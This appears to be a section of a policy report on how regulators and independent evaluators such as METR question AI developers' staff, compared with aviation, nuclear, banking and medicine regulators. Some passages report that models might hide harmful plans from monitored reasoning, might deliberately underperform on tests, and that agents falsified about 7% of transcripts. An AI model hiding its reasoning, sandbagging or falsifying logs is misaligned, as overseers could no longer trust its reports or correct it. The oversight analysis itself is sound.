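In October 2025 Anthropic published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), together with an internal review and a review by METR. The report argued that Anthropic's deployed models posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR received unredacted drafts of the report and the internal review, sample data from tests and written answers, and interviewed "key employees". METR also asked Anthropic to complete an assurance checklist, a list of assumptions that METR's conclusions would depend on.

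METR followed up on several answers, including one about whether training could have taught the model to leave harmful plans out of its written reasoning, where developers look for them. Anthropic later acknowledged that METR's questions had revealed miscommunication within the company on this point, and that working with METR had sped up some changes in its practices. This is probably the clearest example of questioning that uncovered something the developer had not understood. If colleagues disagree without knowing it, any of them could write a confident but mistaken account. But METR asked its questions both in writing and in interviews, so good written questions alone might have revealed the same problem.

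The review also improved Anthropic's report. An earlier version of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the final version listed 3 and 9, partly because Anthropic had revised its text. Anthropic redacted short passages about its training methods, its research and the differences between its models. METR saw the full text and judged the redactions reasonable on balance, but it could not publish Anthropic's answers to the checklist, so readers have to trust METR's judgment of them.

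In early 2026 METR reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR says it saw five passages that are not in the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions (METR, 2026). Anthropic revised the report during the review, and METR published its opinion of the versions dated 11 February and 3 March.

A third review concerned Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating scientific research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* confirms that the claim rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, as the critical forum post had alleged. The survey's main question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Five employees initially did not choose the most reassuring answer. Anthropic messaged them individually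 to clarify their answers, and then reported that none of the 16 thought the model met the threshold.

That was not quite true. Anthropic told METR in correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR expected the company to correct the report. METR also saw the survey's wording, which had a more serious flaw. The most reassuring answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 employees had thought there was a 40% chance, the result would have looked just as good. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, such as months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research.

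This review ran from 6 March to 27 April. METR's reviewers asked Anthropic's staff questions in a shared chat channel, but they received only summaries of the company's exchanges with the five employees. Anthropic could redact sensitive information but made no redactions. Because the process was still a pilot, it could also have blocked publication.

The survey also shows why officials can't assume that people are franker in conversation than on paper. METR thought the employees might have felt more pressure to give reassuring answers in direct messages than on the form, though it saw no sign of strong pressure in this case. The person asking them was acting for their employer, so an outside interviewer might have heard something different. That interviewer would ideally have read the original answers first and then asked each of the five what had changed their mind.

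### Testing o3 without enough information

In spring 2025, by contrast, METR tested OpenAI's o3 for a few weeks before its release and said that it lacked information it needed to interpret the results. It also warned that its tests couldn't rule out deliberate underperformance by the model. Information about how OpenAI had trained the model, and whether OpenAI's own team had got higher scores on similar tasks, would have helped more than further outside testing, which might not have settled the question.

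However, METR lacked documents as well as conversations, and more documents could have filled part of the gap. For its evaluation of GPT-5 later that year, METR used a checklist similar to the one it later gave Anthropic. Charnock and colleagues report that METR has since used a detailed questionnaire to obtain unpublished information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and that none of them required METR to seek approval before publishing. The reviews also differed in the model, the time allowed and the records available, so comparing them can't show how much the interviews contributed. To measure that, a developer could give one team of reviewers only documents and another team the same documents plus access to staff, then compare the flaws each team found.

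### How much access would auditors get?

Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators working inside a developer should have the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers, who work on making models behave as intended. This standard gives both sides a way to settle disputes over access. If a senior researcher could ask an engineer why a monitoring system ignores certain traffic, the evaluator could ask too. The developer would have to grant further requests unless it gave the evaluator a specific reason for refusing.

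Charnock and colleagues also suggest interviews to gather information that no test log could provide. Evaluators would ask alignment researchers whether current techniques will still work in three, six and twelve months and, if not, whether replacements will be ready. The answers would be informed guesses, which the evaluators could later compare with what happened. Partly for this reason, Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to be present permanently and to publish at least every three months. They recognise that people who share an office for a year may become too friendly to criticise each other. Their remedies include rotating the evaluators and having colleagues who work elsewhere review the findings.

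Brundage and colleagues would give auditors more access, including interviews and governance records, when their conclusions need to be more certain. They define four levels of assurance, the first of which matches the best current practice. At the second, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors rely less on what the company tells them. At the fourth, auditors could rule out any significant deception, but Brundage and colleagues think neither of the top two levels is feasible yet. Interviews still rely on what the company tells auditors, through its employees, so they add assurance mainly when auditors can check the answers.

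Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, are more sceptical of embedded evaluators. They favour licensed bodies, independent of developers, that check whether an AI system meets set requirements. They argue that present arrangements depend on developers' goodwill, and that if evaluation on the companies' terms becomes normal, it will serve the companies' purposes. In their scheme, each finding would apply only to a defined system and use, and evaluators would record what they had left out and how this limited their conclusion. METR listed its exclusions at OpenAI in much this way, but OpenAI had helped to choose them.

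Some of these ideas are becoming law. Kalkar and colleagues report that California passed SB 813 in September 2026, which lets the state designate such bodies but doesn't require developers to use them. Illinois will require large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. The auditors will have to find out whether staff followed the company's procedures, which will be hard without speaking to them.

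### The September pledges

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI made pledges close to what Charnock and colleagues propose. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised an outside team ongoing access, with desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic could redact legally privileged, commercially sensitive or security-sensitive material and other parties' confidential information, but it could not redact a finding simply because it was unfavourable. Sam Altman of OpenAI also promised independent evaluators access similar to what employees have.

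Anthropic has since partnered with Accenture to set up an evaluation practice. According to Kalkar and colleagues, disagreements over publishing findings already threaten the independence of the promised evaluations, and limits on time and information cast doubt on their quality. Accenture can supply far more people than METR can, but as a consulting company it also has more reason to keep a large client happy. METR took no payment for its investigation at OpenAI, although it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models to analyse the data. That investigation predates Altman's pledge and remains the best-documented example of embedded evaluation at OpenAI.

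### Will employees speak freely?

METR found OpenAI's researchers forthcoming, but they were talking to fellow researchers at OpenAI's invitation. Staff may be less forthcoming with an official who can fine their company. Charnock and colleagues warn that employees may hold back from reviewers for psychological, organisational or legal reasons, several of which would apply more strongly in an interview with an official.

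A company lawyer who sits in on an interview can correct a misunderstanding or stop an engineer from accidentally giving away a trade secret. But the lawyer works for the company, and an evaluator who thinks her manager stopped a test too early will assume that the manager will hear about it the same day. In internal investigations, American company lawyers normally warn employees that the company controls the confidentiality of their conversations and may later decide to give what they said to the authorities. An official could hold part of the interview with only the evaluator's own lawyer present. The company could then check the transcript for trade secrets before the official shares it with anyone.

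Lawyers also prepare witnesses. An engineer who rereads her logs in a preparation session the day before will give better answers than one who relies on memory, but the session can also teach her the company's preferred wording. If four engineers interviewed separately all describe a discarded batch as "non-representative", the official has probably learned more about their preparation than about the batch. Officials can make answers harder to rehearse by asking each engineer to open the log and explain a particular run.

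Confidentiality agreements may also discourage staff from talking to reviewers. Until 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to promise not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the practice after a public outcry, but employees elsewhere may still be unsure what their own agreements forbid. Such an agreement normally can't excuse a witness from a legal duty to testify, but it may restrict what staff can say in a voluntary conversation with an outside reviewer. The developer should therefore first tell its staff in writing what they are free to discuss.

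Even so, an employee may fear retaliation. She could keep her job but lose interesting work, a promotion or a grant of shares, and find it hard to prove why. Promising not to name her may not help much, because evaluation teams are small. If only one virologist marked the test answers, colleagues will know who complained about the marking. Officials can give her some protection by routinely interviewing everyone who worked on a test, so that an interview doesn't suggest she asked for one.

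An employee may also fear getting something wrong. The US law against knowingly misleading federal officials doesn't cover honest mistakes, but a cautious lawyer may still advise her to say "I don't recall" whenever she is less than certain. An official who wants to know roughly how many runs failed would find "about forty, but check the log" much more useful. Officials can encourage such answers by saying at the start that they expect estimates.

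The right not to incriminate oneself will probably matter less often, because running a poor test is not usually a crime. It would matter if, for example, someone knowingly sent the government false results. In the United States, a witness can refuse to give an answer that might expose her to prosecution, but she can't use this right to protect her employer, and the company has no such right. The authorities can compel her to answer if they grant her immunity, which prevents them from using her answers to prosecute her.

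In *Orkem*, a 1989 competition case, the EU's Court of Justice held that the Commission could make a company answer factual questions but could not make it admit that it had broken the law. If the same principle applies under the AI Act, as seems likely, the AI Office could ask how many runs a team discarded but could not demand an admission that the evaluation was inadequate. Nearly all the useful questions about an evaluation are factual, so this limit would do little to hinder the AI Office.

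### Whistleblower protection in California and the EU

Whistleblower laws protect people from retaliation for reporting wrongdoing, but most of what an evaluator could usefully tell an official is not wrongdoing. California's SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which should include most evaluators. Employers may not punish these employees for disclosing information, or use a contract to stop them, if they have reasonable cause to believe that it reveals a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also give them a way to report concerns anonymously within the company.

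An evaluator who says that the score was still rising when the team stopped testing may have revealed neither a danger nor a breach, so SB 53 may not help her if her manager then passes her over for promotion. Another California law protects employees who give information to a public body's investigation, but only if they reasonably believe that it reveals a violation. SB 53's protection also doesn't extend to contractors, who may do some of the testing. It covers disclosures to the state's attorney general, federal authorities and certain people within the company, but not to METR, Britain's AISI or the EU's AI Office. Telling CAISI about a danger should qualify, because CAISI is a federal body.

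The EU's rules cover more people. Since August 2026 the Whistleblower Directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act, and it protects contractors, trainees and job applicants as well as employees. They can report a suspected breach to the authorities without first telling the company. If the company then dismisses them, it has to prove it had another reason. A confidentiality agreement doesn't prevent them from reporting if they have reasonable grounds to think the disclosure is necessary to reveal a breach. The directive doesn't cover ordinary doubts, but the line between a doubt and a breach is less clear than in California because the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them properly.

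The EU's protection depends on national laws, and an engineer fired by an American company in San Francisco would struggle to rely on them. SB 53 would not clearly protect her either if she had spoken to the AI Office. The people best placed to tell the AI Office about the leading American models may therefore have the weakest protection for doing so.

Reviewers can ask the company about whistleblowing. In 2025, METR asked Anthropic whether any employee had raised concerns through whistleblowing about the risk report or the documents behind it. But a company can disclose only the complaints it knows about. Legislators could largely solve this problem by protecting any truthful answer an employee gives in an authorised interview, whether or not it reveals a breach.

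### Will staff write down fewer doubts?

Protecting people who answer questions does not address the earlier worry that staff will stop writing down their doubts if they expect an official to read them. Developers might also keep fewer minutes or have lawyers attend more meetings.

Some of this risk exists already, because courts can order companies to disclose internal documents. Charnock and colleagues cite Capital One, an American bank that had to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. Anyone at a large AI developer who writes "we gave up too early" should already expect a hostile lawyer to read it one day. Official interviews would add to that worry, perhaps considerably, because lawsuits are occasional, whereas a regulator might question a team after every major release.

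Another reply is that much of the record doesn't depend on staff being candid. Software can log each run, prompt and score automatically, and a regulator can require developers to keep the logs. If a team stopped writing down its doubts, the logs would still show that it had repeated a batch, though not why. Logs can also be falsified. At OpenAI, the investigators estimated that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts, substituting a different command for the one they appeared to run. The examples the investigators found were small and easy to spot, but more capable agents might falsify transcripts more convincingly, and engineers' memories could then become a check on the logs.

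Officials can also give companies a reason to encourage staff to write down objections, by treating a recorded and resolved objection as a sign of careful work and asking more questions when a file contains none. This works only if officials are consistent. If a regulator fined even one developer mainly because an engineer had been frank in a message, lawyers across the industry would repeat the story for years. The regulator could lower that risk by committing in advance to penalise companies for how they handled a doubt, not for recording it.

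Nobody has yet measured how questioning affects what evaluation teams write. OpenAI's researchers knew that METR's visit would be short and that their employer could edit the report, so we can't infer much from their openness about how people would behave under regular official questioning. A regulator could start by questioning staff at a few developers and count the objections in the developers' files before and after. A drop would be hard to interpret, because better tests also lead to fewer objections. If interviews kept turning up doubts that the files didn't contain, that would be stronger evidence that questioning discourages staff from writing them down.

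## How do regulators in aviation, nuclear power, banking and medicine question company experts?

Regulators of aircraft, nuclear reactors, banks and medicines have questioned company specialists for decades. They rarely force anyone to testify, because a manufacturer that wants approval for an aircraft or a drug has good reason to answer, and the largest banks have examiners in the building all year. But regulators in all four industries have missed dangers that company staff could have explained.

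### Aviation: company engineers who work for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve the design of an American airliner before airlines can fly it. The FAA has too few engineers to check everything, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to approve parts of the work on its behalf. When the FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017, about 1,500 Boeing employees had this authority. Boeing paid their salaries, and the FAA office that oversaw them had fewer than fifty staff.

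FAA engineers can question the representatives and other Boeing staff in as much technical detail as a certification requires. They seldom need to compel an answer, because the FAA can withhold its approval. But they need to know what to ask about, and with the 737 MAX they depended on Boeing for that.

The Boeing 737 MAX had new flight-control software called MCAS, which relied on a single sensor and could push the nose down without a command from the pilot. Faulty sensor readings set it off on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and the resulting crashes killed 346 people. Democratic staff of the House Transportation Committee investigated for 18 months. The committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) says the causes included a lack of transparency by Boeing's management and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA".

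Boeing had evidence of the danger years earlier. Business Jet Traveler reports that a company test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to diagnose and respond to an unwanted activation of MCAS. Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. The pilot called the result "catastrophic", according to ASIS International. Boeing didn't tell the FAA, and no rule required it to. An FAA engineer could have asked how long pilots took to respond in testing, and the answer might well have changed the design, but only someone who already suspected that MCAS was important would have asked.

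Boeing later let the software move part of the aircraft's tail about four times as far in a single activation. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about this change, but its key certification engineers and the officials who decided on pilot training did not.

Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the agency about the software. A jury acquitted the chief pilot in 2022, after his lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had never told him about the software's redesign. If that was true, the FAA had been relying on someone who didn't know about the redesign himself. A regulator that talks only to an AI developer's policy staff also risks relying on people who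 don't know the answers.

The authorised representatives did not make up for these gaps. The committee's staff documented several cases in which representatives failed to pass on information that could have improved safety. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded reported perceiving undue pressure. Some FAA specialists objected to parts of Boeing's designs, but FAA managers overruled them "at the behest of Boeing", according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020). Better access to Boeing's engineers would not have helped in those cases, because the specialists had already reached the right people and formed a view.

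### The 2020 reform and its results

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of systems that can change an aircraft's flight path without the pilot's input. The FAA must approve new representatives individually and assign its own safety specialists to advise them. Neither the company nor the FAA may prohibit a representative from communicating with FAA staff. Supervisors at companies that make large airliners may not interfere with representatives' work for the FAA, for example by harassing or threatening them, and can be fined personally if they do.

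The rule on communication stops the company from deciding who may speak to the regulator, but it is narrower than an interview power because it doesn't oblige anyone to answer questions. The EU AI Act's rules on models have no equivalent for evaluation teams, and legislators could add one in a single sentence.

The same law set up an expert panel to examine how well such arrangements work. After more than 250 interviews, the panel reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation by reorganising the management of its representatives. But the panel found that retaliation was still possible, particularly through salaries and decisions about whom to lay off first.

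In September 2025 the FAA proposed about $3.1 million in fines against Boeing for a range of violations. According to the FAA, a Boeing employee had pressed a representative to sign off on a 737 MAX that the representative had found non-compliant, so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule. The pressure had not gone away, but this time the FAA learned of it and acted. One case can't show whether such pressure is now rarer than it was in 2016.

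### Nuclear power: written questions and weekly meetings

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses American reactors and sends applicants its formal questions in writing. *Processing Requests for Additional Information* (2021), an NRC instruction for reviewers, says each request should identify the rule at issue, the problem with the application and the information that would resolve it. Reviewers should avoid open-ended questions and ask for only the relevant parts of a report. They should aim for reasonable assurance of safety, not "zero risk".

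The instruction also tells reviewers to explain why a question matters. In one example, a reviewer notes that the application has a 5% margin to the regulatory limit and that the unresolved issue could eliminate much of that margin. The applicant can then see how its answer could change the conclusion.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can require written statements under oath, and it may deny an application if the applicant fails to answer within 30 days or another period set by the NRC. The applicant is responsible for answering and decides who drafts the reply. Engineers usually speak to NRC reviewers during an audit, in which the reviewers read the company's internal documents and discuss them with its staff.

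*Audit Summary for the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Audit* (Vivanco, 2026) describes one such audit, which ran from July 2025 to March 2026. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) wanted to build a reactor at Clinch River in Tennessee. At the start of each week, Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reviewers uploaded their questions. TVA posted answers in an electronic reading room or asked for a clarification call, and the two sides met weekly to discuss what an adequate answer would contain. They settled most questions this way, and the NRC sent formal requests about the rest. TVA supplemented its application seven times as a result. *Clinch River construction permit recommendation follows safety evaluation* (Nuclear News, 2026) reports that the NRC's staff recommended in June 2026 that the agency grant the permit.

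The NRC cannot base a licence on what an engineer says in these meetings alone, because the company must formally submit any information the NRC relies on. Reviewers can send the company a short request to confirm a statement from a meeting or a figure they saw in a document. This lets engineers explain a problem informally, while the company has to formally confirm only the points the NRC relies on. The same approach would suit AI evaluation teams, because an evaluator could give an estimate and the company could confirm the exact number later.

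### A question about worn tubes

Questioning company experts can take considerable persistence, as the NRC found when it reviewed a small reactor designed by NuScale, an American company. Water boils inside long tubes in the reactor, and under some conditions its flow can start to oscillate. The tubes may then slide against their supports and wear. NRC reviewers asked about the forces on the tubes, the wear, and how often a reactor might run in this condition during its 60-year life. According to NuScale's *Response to SDAA Audit Question*, the company first replied that part of the analysis was still in development and that the reactor's eventual operator would be responsible for analysing the tubes.

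On 16 October 2023 the reviewers asked for a schedule and repeated, on each of the three points, that they "cannot make a safety finding" without the information. NuScale then supplied one calculation of fatigue in the tubes and another of sliding and wear. The reviewers gave feedback on 22 October 2024, and NuScale revised the wear calculation. In a later answer, NuScale cited the revised version to support its rule that operators must plug any tube with a flaw at least 40% of the way through the wall. That answer also referred to a formal NRC request on the same subject. Power Magazine reports that the design eventually passed the NRC's review.

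NuScale had tried to leave the question for a future operator to answer, much as an AI developer might say that the businesses using its model are responsible for preventing misuse. The reviewers, whose approval NuScale needed, did not accept this. Outsiders can follow the argument in the published documents but can't judge NuScale's answer, because the company removed the predicted wear as proprietary.

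Reviewers also look for inconsistencies between parts of an application. In April 2024 they noticed that one of NuScale's accident analyses assumed that valves were fully closed after 18 seconds, while another allowed 30 seconds for a feedwater valve. They also asked how the company could rely on that valve to limit an accident that the valve itself might have started. NuScale replied that a valve that opens by mistake can still close afterwards. It defended its assumptions but clarified the description of the water pumps in its safety report. It marked each changed passage with the number of the question that prompted it.

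Some exchanges are much quicker. NuScale received another question on 28 June 2024, answered it on 22 July and had the NRC's written comments by 2 August. In its next reply, NuScale agreed that two of the reactor's automatic shutdown signals might not stop certain accidents that begin at low power, and pointed to two other signals that would.

The NRC also stations inspectors permanently at operating plants, which must give them the same access as regular employees. Even so, it missed a serious danger at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In 2001 it asked the company about cracks that could let acid leak. The company's written answers misled the NRC about how thoroughly staff had inspected the reactor's lid, and partly because of those answers, the NRC let the plant run until February 2002. In March workers found that leaking acid had eaten through the lid's thick steel, leaving only a thin inner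 lining. The company later paid $28 million to settle the criminal case, and juries convicted two former employees of misleading the NRC. Asking to see the video of the earlier inspections would probably have been a better check than another sworn statement.

### Banking: examiners in the building

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises American national banks, keeps resident examiners at the largest ones. The Federal Reserve also assigns dedicated teams to large banks. The law allows OCC examiners to look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers and agents under oath. Examiners normally ask questions without requiring an oath, and banks usually answer because a poor rating can prevent them from expanding.

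Some questions that bank examiners ask resemble those a regulator might ask an AI evaluation team. Banks use statistical models to estimate things such as how many borrowers will default, and a mistake in a model can hide a large risk. Under guidance that the OCC and the Federal Reserve issued in 2011, banks were supposed to have people independent of a model's developers validate each important model. An examiner could therefore ask a validator which assumptions she had disputed, and the developer what had changed as a result. Few AI developers have a comparable team of validators, although signatories of the White House accord have promised a team to check their monitoring.

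The agencies replaced that guidance on 17 April 2026. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the new version still covers validation, but it sets no enforceable standards, and examiners will not criticise a bank for departing from it. The agencies expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative AI and AI agents because the agencies consider them too new and fast-changing, though they plan to ask for comments on how banks use them. Examiners can still ask questions, but they no longer have an agreed standard for judging the answers, and they have no such guidance for language models.

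JPMorgan's losses in 2012 show how resident examiners can fail to use their access. Traders at the bank's London office lost at least $6.2 billion on complex bets on companies' debts. In January of that year, the bank had introduced a new model that roughly halved the risk it reported on these trades. The bank's investigation later found that a spreadsheet behind the model divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which made price movements look half as large as they were. The OCC had about 65 examiners at the bank, and a Senate investigation criticised them for failing to question a model that had lowered the reported risk so much. They could have asked why the figure had fallen when the trades had not become safer.

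Supervisors of Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023, asked questions but acted slowly on what they learned. They had 31 unresolved findings against the bank when it collapsed. In 2022 the bank's model showed too much exposure to rising interest rates. Its managers then assumed that customers would leave their money in the bank for longer, which reduced the exposure on paper. The Federal Reserve called this change poorly supported in its review of the failure. An AI evaluation team could similarly adjust how it scores a test after seeing a result above the threshold.

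### Do resident examiners become too friendly?

Examiners who see the same bankers every day may come to share their views, a problem economists call regulatory capture. In 2009 the New York Fed, the regional Federal Reserve bank that supervises much of Wall Street, asked David Beim of Columbia University to find out why it had missed the dangers before the financial crisis. Staff told him that colleagues deferred too much to banks and feared contradicting their superiors. Carmen Segarra, a New York Fed examiner assigned to Goldman Sachs, secretly recorded meetings in which colleagues seemed reluctant to confront the bank. She said the New York Fed fired her in 2012 for refusing to soften a critical finding. The New York Fed denied this, and a court dismissed her lawsuit.

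This evidence is troubling, but it comes from interviews and recordings at one institution, so it can't show how common capture is. There is also evidence that close supervision works. In a 2020 study of Federal Reserve supervision, the economists Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser found that banks receiving more attention from supervisors had less risky loans without growing more slowly. But they measured attention in general, not the effect of stationing examiners inside a bank.

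Bank supervisors try to limit capture by rotating staff. The OCC changes the examiner in charge of each large bank at least every five years, and senior examiners must wait a year before taking a job at a bank they supervised. After each rotation, the new examiner needs time to learn how the bank works. This would be a bigger problem in AI, where few people could replace an experienced evaluator.

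Resident examiners have nonetheless influenced thinking about AI. ARC, the non-profit whose evaluation team became METR, proposed using the New York Fed's teams embedded in banks as a model for AI auditing. The US Commerce Department's NTIA cites the proposal in *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024). The main attraction of embedded teams was probably continuous access, which a visit of a few days can't provide.

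### Medicine: inspections of trial sites

A drug company has to persuade the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it in the United States. Most of the evidence comes from clinical trials. The company pays for these trials, and doctors run them at hospitals and clinics. FDA inspectors visit some of these sites to check the data and the treatment of patients. They may also inspect the company and contractors that manage its trials. They go abroad mainly when a foreign site's data are critical to the decision on a drug.

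When the FDA inspects a clinical trial, it combines interviews with records. In training slides, the FDA lists questions for the doctor in charge, such as how the company chose her, how she recruited patients, and whether anyone departed from the trial's plan or any patients had serious side effects. Inspectors then look at the plan, training records, financial interests and the log of who carried out which task. They can also check the company's submitted data against patients' medical records. If a doctor says that a trained nurse took every measurement, the inspector can check the nurse's name, her training and the dates she worked.

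Northwestern University's *FDA Site Inspection Guidance for Investigators and Staff* (2023) explains that the rules expressly require a doctor running a trial to let inspectors see and copy its records. The rules don't as clearly require the doctor to answer questions aloud. But a doctor who won't explain a discrepancy risks losing the right to test new drugs, and the FDA can ignore data it doesn't trust. Inspectors talk to the site's staff daily during the visit and give them a list of possible violations at the end. According to the FDA, the list contains the inspector's observations, and another part of the agency judges their significance. The staff can therefore correct a misunderstanding before anyone rules on it. An AI regulator could easily adopt this practice.

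FDA inspectors visit few clinical trial sites, usually after the trial is over. The health department's inspector general estimated in 2007 that the FDA had inspected about 1% of trial sites in the preceding years. Even rare inspections can deter fraud, because doctors don't know whether they will be inspected, and the FDA can choose sites that contributed many patients or had unusual results. An AI regulator with few staff could choose a few evaluations at each developer and examine them thoroughly.

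### Medicine: questions in public

For some difficult decisions, the FDA convenes an advisory committee of outside doctors, statisticians and other experts. The company's scientists present their evidence, FDA reviewers present their own analysis, and the committee questions both, normally in public. The company chooses its speakers, who don't testify under oath. The committee's vote doesn't bind the FDA, but if the company's statistician can't explain a result, the committee may vote against the product and the company's share price may fall.

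When an FDA advisory committee questions a company in public, its questions are limited by what the committee knows. In January 2003, one committee considered the antibiotic Ketek, partly on the basis of a safety trial with about 24,000 patients. FDA inspectors had already found serious problems at the site that enrolled the most patients, and the site's doctor later went to prison for fraud. David Ross, a former FDA reviewer, wrote that nobody told the committee about the inspectors' findings. The committee voted 11 to 1 to recommend approval. The FDA approved Ketek in 2004 and withdrew most of its approved uses in 2007, after reports of severe liver damage.

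Aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, shows what a committee can do when it has the full analysis. Its developer, Biogen, stopped two trials in March 2019 because early results suggested they would fail. With more data, a high dose seemed to slow patients' decline in one trial but not in the other. An FDA statistician set out his objections in the documents for the committee. In November 2020 the FDA asked the committee whether the favourable trial could serve as the primary evidence that the drug worked. Ten members said no, one was uncertain, and none said yes. The FDA approved the drug anyway in June 2021, on the different ground that it reduced deposits in the brain. Three committee members resigned in protest, and Biogen abandoned the drug in 2024.

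The committee could not stop the approval, but anyone could see which doubts the FDA had overridden. A similar panel could publicly ask an AI developer why it repeated a test or set aside a bad result, though the panel would have to discuss tests related to biological weapons in private.

### Comparing the four industries

| Industry | Who answers | How deep questions go | Whether answers are compulsory | A notable failure |
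|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | Authorised representatives and other company engineers | Single systems, assumptions about pilots and test results | The company must disclose safety-critical information and needs the FAA's approval | Key FAA engineers did not know how powerful MCAS had become |
| Nuclear power | The applicant in writing; its engineers in audits | Individual calculations and valve timings | The NRC can require sworn statements and deny an application | Davis-Besse's owner gave misleading answers |
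| Banking | Managers, model developers and validators | Any of the bank's affairs, including its models | Examiners can question officers and agents under oath | Examiners did not question JPMorgan's new risk model |
| Medicine | Trial doctors and staff at sites; company scientists at hearings | Single patients' records and the statistical analysis | Access to records is compulsory; hearings are voluntary, but the company needs approval | The committee on Ketek did not know about the inspectors' findings |

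These regulators have several powers that an AI regulator lacks. In the EU, the United States and Britain, a developer does not need a licence to release a new model. When NRC reviewers wrote that they could not make a safety finding, NuScale had to satisfy them or give up its application. An AI developer that receives the same message can generally release the model and argue later, unless the regulator has grounds for an emergency order. The exchange about NuScale's tubes lasted more than a year, and an AI developer might replace its model twice in that time.

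*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes to close this gap with an approval system modelled on the FAA's. The regulator would authorise large training runs in advance, agree with the developer on experiments for each safety requirement, and approve the model only if the results met every requirement. In support, the paper cites American commercial aviation's record of only two deaths between 2010 and 2024. That count makes the certification process look better than it is, because it leaves out the 346 people who died on foreign airlines in an aircraft the FAA had certified. Needing a licence would still give a developer a strong reason to answer questions, as it does in the other industries.

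The proposal also acknowledges that regulators would need a complete list of requirements and reliable experiments to test them, both of which are hard to produce. Older regulators have had decades to develop theirs. An FAA engineer can compare a pilot's reaction time with the expected four seconds, and an FDA inspector can compare a trial with the plan written before it began. An official who asks whether an AI developer's elicitation was adequate usually has no agreed figure to compare it with. The best available substitute is often a specific promise in the developer's safety framework.

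Trained inspectors are just as hard to replace. The NRC has had between 2,000 and 3,000 staff in recent years for fewer than 100 operating reactors, and it charges applicants by the hour for much of its review work. Bank examiners train for several years before they lead examinations. The EU's AI Office has about 40 people working on AI safety, fewer than the OCC had at JPMorgan alone when the OCC failed to ask about the bank's new model.

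## What can a developer keep secret, and from whom?

Developers have good reasons to keep some of what their evaluation teams know from rivals and the public, but those reasons don't necessarily apply to regulators. When a regulator can demand an answer, a developer can rarely refuse on grounds of commercial secrecy, which mostly limits whom the regulator may tell afterwards. CAISI and Britain's AISI can't demand answers, so a developer may withhold whatever it likes from them, and a credible promise of confidentiality is one of the few ways they can learn more.

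### What the law lets a developer refuse

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) lists what a developer might want to hide from an outside evaluator, including the model's weights, architecture and training data, the training methods, and the details of its safeguards. The paper cites an estimate that better designs and training methods halve the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months, so a rival that learned a new method could save a great deal of money. If the estimate is right, many such secrets also lose much of their value within a few years.

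| What the developer wants to withhold | Can it refuse a binding demand? | Whom the regulator may tell |
|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets, such as training methods | No, if the regulator needs them | Officials and experts with a duty of secrecy; others usually see a redacted version |
| Hazardous details, such as a working cyberattack | Not merely because they are dangerous, but classified material is an exception | Only people who need them for the assessment |
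| Security arrangements | No | Only people who need them for the assessment |
| Confidential legal advice | Usually, though the rules differ between countries | Nobody, unless the company agrees |
| Personal data | No, but the regulator may ask only for what it needs | People who need it for the same purpose, often without names |
| Other firms' information | Usually not, even if a contract promises secrecy | As for trade secrets, and the other firm may object |

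Classified material is an exception because the developer has no authority to share it. A developer that passed results from CAISI's classified testing to the EU's AI Office without the US government's permission could be committing a crime.

A developer's strongest ground for withholding information is that it is confidential legal advice. American law protects such advice from a company's own lawyers as well as from outside ones. In competition cases, the EU's Court of Justice has protected only advice from independent lawyers who are qualified in Europe. If the AI Office follows the same rule, it could read an in-house lawyer's emailed advice about a worrying test result, while the FTC could not. Neither system protects the underlying facts, so an engineer can't refuse to say how many runs failed just because she has told a lawyer.

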